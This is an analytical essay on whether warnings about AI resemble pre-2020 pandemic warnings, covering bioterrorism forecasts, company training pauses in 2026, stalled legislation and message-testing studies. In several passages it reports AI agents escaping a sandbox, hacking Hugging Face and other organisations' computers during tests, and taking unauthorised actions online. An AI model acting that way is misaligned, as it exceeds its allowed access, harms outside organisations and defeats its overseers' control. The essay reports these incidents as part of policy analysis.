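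In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. After seeing the actual results, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the risk, and their opinions moved closer together. Because so few novices finished, the forecasters had little reason to lower their estimates much.

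The same follow-up reports that superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. The experts' knowledge of pathogens may not have helped them much in predicting how beginners would get on with a chatbot. One trial is too little evidence to rank the two groups, but it suggests that governments should ask both for forecasts rather than simply trust specialists.

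AI developers test their own models for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing them. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, these tests alone do not show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise, and experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat. The report tries to work out the increase using a simple model based on past cases and expert estimates. For instance, it models how the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would change if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a complex pathogen.

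The danger implied by a model's test result depends on how many people want to start an epidemic. If 1,000 people wanted to and 1% had the ability, ten people could do it. If AI raised that share to 11%, 110 could. If only ten people wanted to start one, the same change would raise the expected number able to do so from 0.1 to 1.1. The test result is the same in both cases, but the danger is a hundred times greater in the first. Developers can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic, although they can measure their models' knowledge.

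The same-hazard version's premise about the damage is therefore strong, but its premise about AI's contribution is uncertain. This uncertainty matters most for restrictions that apply only to AI, since general precautions against outbreaks are worth having whether or not AI adds to the risk.

### Which AI warnings the comparison supports

The resemblance to pandemics therefore depends on which danger the warning is about.

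| Danger | Precedent | Path to harm | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Many natural pandemics | Clear, except for how much AI adds | Strong |
| Hacking by AI systems | Real attacks, none catastrophic | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Mass unemployment | Earlier waves of automation | Disputed, and probably gradual | Weak |
| Extinction through loss of control | Small incidents only | Disputed at several steps | Weak |

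Hacking resembles pandemics in one useful way, since governments and companies can look for specific weaknesses before anyone attacks. For example, they can count the hospitals that run outdated software. The comparison is weaker for the collapse of a whole society, which no attack has yet come close to causing.

Earlier machines destroyed some kinds of jobs and created others, and Clarke said in his interview about AI that nobody knew whether the next wave would be different. Governments also measure unemployment monthly. A government that waited for the first signs of job losses from AI would probably lose some time, but the damage would not double every few days, as it did with COVID-19 in the spring of 2020.

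Among warnings about AI, those about loss of control least resemble pandemic warnings on precedent, mechanism and agreement, though loss of control could do the most harm. The danger could still be large, but COVID-19 is hardly any help in estimating it, so anyone who wants governments to pay for expensive precautions has to defend the disputed steps in the argument one by one. Yudkowsky urges hurry because he thinks that by the time people know how close the danger is, it will be too late to act. If he is right, waiting for a precedent would be a terrible mistake. But the same could be said of any imaginary catastrophe that gives no notice, so the claim that there will be no notice needs its own evidence.

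## Are warnings about AI being ignored?

The Cassandra argument assumes that governments are again failing to act, this time on AI, and its name implies that they are failing because they don't believe the warnings. The events of 2026 don't fully match either assumption.

A warning can fail because the people in charge never hear it, don't believe it, believe it but do nothing, or do too little. British ministers did too little when they failed to act on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The right response depends on why the warning failed. Better evidence may persuade a minister who doubts the danger, but it will not persuade one who already accepts it and refuses to pay for precautions.

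### Who has heard the warnings, and who believes them

People in power have heard the warnings about AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement with more than 300 signatures. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

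The May statement warned of a hazard but proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and experts had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton did not sign that letter, because he thought people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. Other experts objected to the May statement because they thought talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Some suspected that the chief executives wanted this.

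In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, where "frontier" refers to the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as asking people to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is more cautious than asking for one. Mowshowitz also writes that many people became far more alarmed once they learned how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives".

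Voters are also paying attention. In one exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This does not show that they fear a catastrophe, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for the electricity they use. Voters in the same elections passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

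President Trump has heard the warnings and rejects them. Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning* reports that in September he dismissed concern about the speed of AI development as "conspiracy" and said the existing justice system could deal with any bad uses. He still announced a new institution, an "AI Force".

Bill Gates thinks the problem is that executives hide their worries about AI. In an August interview with The New York Times, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that executives who understand AI are very worried in private but tell one another to keep quiet while they try to raise the next trillion dollars. If he is right, they believe the warnings but have a financial reason not to say so. Gates named nobody, so outsiders cannot check his claim. The claim also fits the two best-known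 companies less well than it did in August, because by the end of September Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were both warning publicly about loss of human control.

His other complaint is easier to test. He said the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control. If he is right, the companies failed to act on their own warning.

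### What the companies have done

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. It did so after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests.

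OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend.

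UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had already moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

The delay looks like the kind of costly, unilateral step that would show a company believes its own warning, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, questions that interpretation. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company also released new models on 9 November, ten days before it first sold shares to the public.

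The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic did postpone something. In the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei published his essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there was no sign that they considered it costly.

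An earlier decision may be stronger evidence, because it held back a finished product and for longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. This account also comes from the company.

### Whether six weeks is enough

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Research continues during the delay, so the next model starts later but from a more advanced position. He thinks his estimate is slightly too low.

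A waiting period does better in the same model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

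These are medians from very wide ranges, produced by people who favour a much longer slowdown. The figures also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. If, during the six weeks, Anthropic's engineers fixed a weakness that a thief would otherwise have used to steal the model, the delay would have prevented serious harm even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later.

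The larger disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful choices can make the risks very small. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

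A list of pauses cannot show whether people have done enough, because that also depends on how likely disaster is. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree about everything Anthropic did and still disagree about whether it was enough.

### What American governments have done

Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack almost at once, but had not passed a law on it by late November. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee four months later.

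The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside "structured testing", but the attack began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. Even when responding to a real incident, legislators wrote a remedy for a somewhat different one, much as British planners had prepared for influenza before COVID-19.

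Other bills had stalled or were still changing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". By December one of its two main authors was rewriting it, and the other had not agreed to the changes. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed.

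The reported prospects for Senate action on AI safety before the elections faded within a week. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On 15 September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By the next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as essentially gone.

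The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also notes reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. The president can veto any bill Congress passes.

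Some states have acted on their own. California has several AI laws. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to his bill, which had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote and then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill evidently did not turn most primary voters against him, though they may have been voting on other issues.

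The Trump administration preferred a voluntary agreement. In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocates outside evaluation across the industry but isn't enforceable in court. Gates had rejected this approach in August, when officials and executives were discussing voluntary measures: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!"

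The companies also see the weakness of voluntary restraint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. A company that pauses bears all of the disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit, including competitors that carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in rules that bind their competitors, but this does not make the reasoning wrong.

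### How this compares with pandemics before 2020

The four failure points make it possible to compare AI with pandemics between 2015 and 2019, though few of the measures match exactly.

| | Pandemics, 2015–2019 | AI, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Little press coverage of Event 201 | A major factor for 56% of American voters, together with data centres |
| Outside inspection | 102 countries had volunteered by July 2019 | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
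| Binding rules | A treaty on outbreaks, though only a third of countries had the capacities it required | In the United States, some state laws and pending federal bills |
| International cooperation | A joint programme of about 30 countries and organisations | An American plan for an incident hotline with China |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic's evaluators may see more than a visiting health inspector would, but health inspections in 102 countries cover a much larger share of the world than evaluations at one company cover of the AI industry.

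AI has had more public attention than pandemics did before COVID-19, but the institutions for dealing with pandemics were far more developed. Spending is harder to compare because much of the effort on AI safety is staff time inside companies.

The obstacles to action also differ. Hardly anyone in 2019 stood to gain from a shortage of masks, and governments neglected preparation mainly because it brought them no credit. Slowing AI down would cost some of the world's richest companies money, and the president openly opposes tighter rules. People who call AI the new pandemic may therefore wrongly expect indifference rather than opposition. A reminder may be enough to move an indifferent government, but opponents have to be answered or outvoted.

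The timing of the comparison makes the response to AI warnings look better. The incidents of 2026 were only months old in December, so the closest equivalent is the burst of emergency spending during the Ebola epidemic, which soon faded. A fair comparison with 2019 would have to wait until a few years have passed without such incidents, giving people time to lose interest in AI safety.

### Does visible danger bring a response?

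Two essays from 2020 draw opposite lessons from COVID-19 about whether people will respond to danger from AI in time.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) considers what would happen if AI transformed the world gradually. She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because it would give society time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

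Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same three advantages and that most institutions wasted them. These institutions had experience with SARS but did not apply its lessons more generally. Many countries failed to use February 2020 to buy protective equipment and build up testing. In March, some articles were still comparing the virus to influenza. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one, though she calls her essay fairly speculative.

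The second essay, *coronavirus as a test run for x risks*, appeared on the forum LessWrong a few months into the pandemic. It accepts that preparation was poor but argues that people then reacted much more strongly than many had predicted. It calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in one of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. The essay argues that governments and individuals have a strong short-term aversion to danger, which fades when the threat is no longer close.

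He supports this with predictions that turned out too gloomy. On 1 March 2020, one forum member expected the virus to kill between 190 million and 760 million people. The later estimate of about 22 million excess deaths is less than an eighth of the lower figure. Scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but more people complied than they expected. He acknowledges that part of the error came from early data, which exaggerated how many infected people would need hospital treatment.

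Frightened people stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when they fell. As a result, the number of people each patient infected, on average, tended towards one, even in places with little planning. Government action could push that number lower, and European lockdowns brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The essay suggests that this brake would have stopped a virus whose patients each infected 1.5 to 2 others at the start, but could not have stopped one whose patients each infected eight. It also depends on people knowing how great the danger currently is. For AI, the author imagines years of small warning signs and minor disasters, then a sudden panic and bans on development, either just before the crisis or just after it is too late.

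The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Both authors think institutions prepare badly, and neither claims that a late reaction is always enough. They disagree about whether the reaction to AI would come soon enough to help, which depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast people respond.

Governments took about two months to react to COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. If infections doubled every three days, they would have doubled 20 times, growing about a millionfold. If some danger from AI doubled every six months, it would grow by only 26% in two months. Under these assumptions, a response that was disastrously slow for the virus could be fast enough for AI.

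But legislation takes much longer than two months. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law took two years to pass, the danger would have doubled four times by then, making it 16 times as great. The calculation also assumes that the danger grows smoothly, which would be wrong if a system suddenly became able to escape human control.

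A reader of the LessWrong essay raised what may be the best objection to applying its argument to AI. Staying at home in March 2020 protected the person who did it as well as everyone else, so selfish people helped without needing to cooperate. A company that stops training a model puts itself at a disadvantage and may lose its lead to a competitor. Fear would produce much less restraint in that situation without a law or agreement that bound every company at once.

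Another reader warned that a ban might not last if it came only when AI was close to surpassing humans. Researchers could then make up the difference by finding more efficient methods, even if the law limited their computing power.

### Which view the incidents of 2026 support

The companies' reaction gives some support to the LessWrong essay. Two leading developers stopped some of their training within about six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, whereas governments before 2020 went years without fixing known gaps in pandemic preparedness.

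The reaction in Congress looks more like what Krakovna feared. Members introduced a bill within two days, but Congress passed no law in the months that followed, although the danger had become easier to see. KTVU lists similar disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September, all involving AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

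These incidents are closer to SARS than to the spring of 2020, and they show whether institutions learn from small disasters, which was Krakovna's question. So far, the companies have learned faster than Congress. The incidents don't properly test the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, which concerns people who fear for their own lives, because few people felt personally threatened by a break-in at a software company.

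Anthropic's delay in November fits neither essay well. If Amodei's account is accurate, the company acted before any incident forced it to, which both authors thought institutions rarely do. Anthropic was also only one company, and its competitors were free to carry on.

The reaction also depended on what companies chose to reveal. Google disclosed the May break-ins in September, and only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. For more than three months, voters and legislators could not have reacted to the break-ins.

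## Does the comparison with COVID-19 persuade people?

People usually compare AI with COVID-19 to persuade others, but even a sound argument may fail to do that. A search found no experiments that test the comparison in messages about AI.

Such an experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group to read a warning about AI and the other half to read the same warning with a passage about the pandemic added, then ask everyone the same questions. The group would have to be large, because one paragraph rarely changes opinion much. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each half (16/0.1²) to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.

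Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which mentions pandemics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Everyone read the same wording, so the results don't show whether mentioning pandemics affected agreement. The statement also mentions pandemics only to indicate how high a priority reducing the risk from AI should be, and does not claim that anyone ignored experts' warnings.

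### What message tests have found

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk, which includes human extinction, came last. If these results are a guide, the same-hazard version of the Cassandra argument may interest more people than a comparison between COVID-19 and loss of control. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade some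 people.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people are hard to persuade about extinction because they avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A comparison with COVID-19 might make exponential growth and unfamiliar dangers easier to grasp, since nearly everyone lived through the pandemic and saw how fast cases could rise. But it could also remind people of death and make the avoidance worse. None of the six themes was the pandemic, so both effects are speculative.

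A real incident involving AI may be more persuasive than expert warnings or analogies. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In July they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

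Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the attack gave listeners an example of AI doing harm, which COVID-19 cannot do. The July participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants companies to report incidents may not need to persuade voters that AI resembles a pandemic.

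Making a danger feel closer does not always change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding (1,007 participants) and one on protecting satellites from hackers (894 participants), in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading an expert's short account of the same risk, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It shifted views on policy by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. A reminder of COVID-19 might similarly make disaster feel close without winning much support for rules on AI.

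Other research doesn't settle whether reading about an AI catastrophe changes minds. In Wilson's small pilot study, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with educational material, though they may have said so partly because they could tell what the researcher hoped to hear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) showed AI experts short texts on safety and found a slight shift towards concern, too small to rule out chance. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of the American public, which the researchers ran four times because the first results were "very confusing".

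### What false alarms do to later warnings

People who have heard many false alarms may stop heeding warnings. Much of the evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) used records of American tornadoes from 1986 onwards to test whether tornadoes hurt more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. It found strong evidence that they do, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with more false alarms than average. Such areas may also differ in other ways, so the finding does not prove that residents ignored the warnings.

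Storm forecasters could reduce false alarms by waiting until they were more certain. The Christian Science Monitor reports that they have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, but their skill has not improved, so they are more likely to miss storms and give people less time to take cover. Simmons still thinks reducing false alarms is worthwhile.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied the same problem in a laboratory. It analysed the decisions of 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20% (1,000/5,000).

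A computer program advised most of the students. When it applied the 20% threshold correctly, it recommended salt on 45 nights, 29 of which had no freeze, so the best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. Good warnings about other rare and costly disasters will also usually look wrong afterwards.

Some students had a program with a lower threshold, which recommended salt whenever the chance was 10% or more. They trusted it less, rating it 2.33 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.63 for the program that used the correct threshold. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* notes that false alarms had a moderate effect.

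Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. With the correct threshold, students who also saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30%, which cut the false alarms from 29 to 18, made no clear difference. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) similarly advises agencies that being open with the public can reduce scepticism.

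However, an earlier experiment with the same task suggests that probabilities can discourage people from acting. When the chance of a freeze was just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Someone who hears that the yearly risk of an AI disaster is 1% may likewise do nothing, even if a cheap precaution would be worthwhile. In a later experiment, students did best when they were given both a probability and a recommendation.

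These results apply only loosely to AI. The students received 60 forecasts about one hazard from one source, whereas warnings about AI come from many people and concern many harms. Few of these warnings have a date, and some of the dates are years away. Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology had a deadline of 2010 and failed. Shumer's forecast about office work covers one to five years from February 2026, so nobody can fairly call it wrong before 2031. Gates's claim that AI could already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions has no deadline, and a year without an attack would not refute it.

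Listeners may still treat such a year as a false alarm and blame everyone who warns about AI for one person's mistake. The Blaze's *Bill Gates is freaking out over AI* quotes Altman as admitting that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" for AI's spread through the workforce. The article presents this as a sign that the AI race is slowing and a reason to hope that people will keep their jobs. A reader could easily come away less worried about both jobs and biological weapons, though a missed forecast about jobs is very weak evidence about biological weapons.

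People who issue warnings can reduce this danger by saying which harm they mean and how likely they think it is to happen by a given date. This makes their warnings easier to prove wrong, which is probably why many of them prefer to be vague.

### Gates and other messengers

Gates was fairly popular in early 2025. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 49% of American voters viewed him favourably and 38% unfavourably. He was the only billionaire in the survey whom more people liked than disliked. Musk was viewed favourably by 44% and unfavourably by 47%, according to Napolitan News Service's *Favorability of America's Top Billionaires* (2025). A Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults that February also put Gates's favourability at 49%, as Voronoi reports.

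These figures are out of date. In January 2026 the US Justice Department released millions of files from its investigation of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to Reuters' *Few Americans see Trump administration delivering justice in Epstein cases*, the files indicated that after Epstein's guilty plea in 2008, Gates met him repeatedly to discuss expanding Gates's philanthropy. Gates has called associating with Epstein a mistake and denies doing or seeing anything illicit. OK! Magazine's *Bill Gates' Public Image Takes a Hit After Epstein Scandal* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Gates's popularity and trustworthiness fell steeply in both his own staff's tracking and YouGov's data, but gives no numbers.

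None of these polls asked whether people trust Gates about AI, and someone can dislike him and still take his warning seriously. But the fall in his popularity makes it easy for critics to avoid his reasons. *Bill Gates Has a Plan to Save His Reputation* (Pinsker, 2026) presents the AI warning as an attempt to repair his image. Even if that were his motive, the danger would be just as large, but a speaker who relies on Gates's record on pandemics will still have to spend time defending him.

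Critics also say that the people who built AI have no right to warn about it. The Blaze complains that the tech elite "created this problem" and now "have the nerve to warn everyone", and it points out that Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the article accepts much of the warning. It lists Gates's fears about crime and children and says that both are already coming true. Distrust of the industry therefore does not always lead to complacency about AI.

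That distrust is common. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of about 1,200 adults in which 71% said so. An association of smaller technology companies, which had an interest in the result, paid for that poll. People who distrust developers may dismiss their warnings as marketing, or conclude that such companies need strict rules.

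### Two ways of putting the case

A speaker can cite COVID-19 to argue either that experts have been right before or that preparing early costs less than reacting late. Both arguments sound like common sense, but they commit the speaker to different claims.

The first wording commits the speaker to a flattering history of the pandemic and to the view that people who warn about AI are reliable in the same way. A critic who knows nothing about AI can rebut it by citing the swine flu campaign of 1976 or the advisers who prepared Britain for influenza. The critic can also ask which experts the speaker means, since AI researchers disagree. The wording also depends on the audience's trust, and *US Nationwide Polling* (2026), a February survey of 8,040 American adults, lists lack of trust among the reasons for vaccine hesitancy.

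The second wording does not depend on anyone's reputation. Gates used a version of it in August, when he wrote of AI that "right now we are not preparing for it", as Hutchinson reported. A speaker who uses this wording needs to say what the preparation is, what it costs and how much better it works than reacting late. The speaker also needs to estimate how likely the disaster is, which the slogan leaves out.

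The missing probability can change the answer. Suppose a government either prepares early or reacts late. Preparing costs C and averts a share e of the loss L. Reacting late costs K, which the government pays only if the disaster happens, and averts a smaller share f. Preparing early has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (K + (e − f)L).

If the loss from a disaster is 100, preparing costs 1 and averts 40% of it, and reacting late costs 5 and averts 20%, then preparing is worth the money only when the probability of disaster is above 1 / (5 + 20), or 4%. If the probability is only 1%, the government would spend 1 to save an expected 0.25, so preparing would waste money even though it costs less than reacting late.

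A critic of the second wording therefore has to argue that the disaster is too unlikely, that the precaution would not work, or that waiting would reveal a better one. These objections require some knowledge of AI, and answering them helps a government decide what to do. A halt to training is much easier to argue against than a small team of analysts.

Nobody seems to have tested which wording persuades more people. The limited evidence favours the second wording, provided the speaker names a specific measure. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about concrete risks worked better than appeals to consensus, and the conservatives in Engagious's groups preferred specific safeguards to "more regulation" in general.
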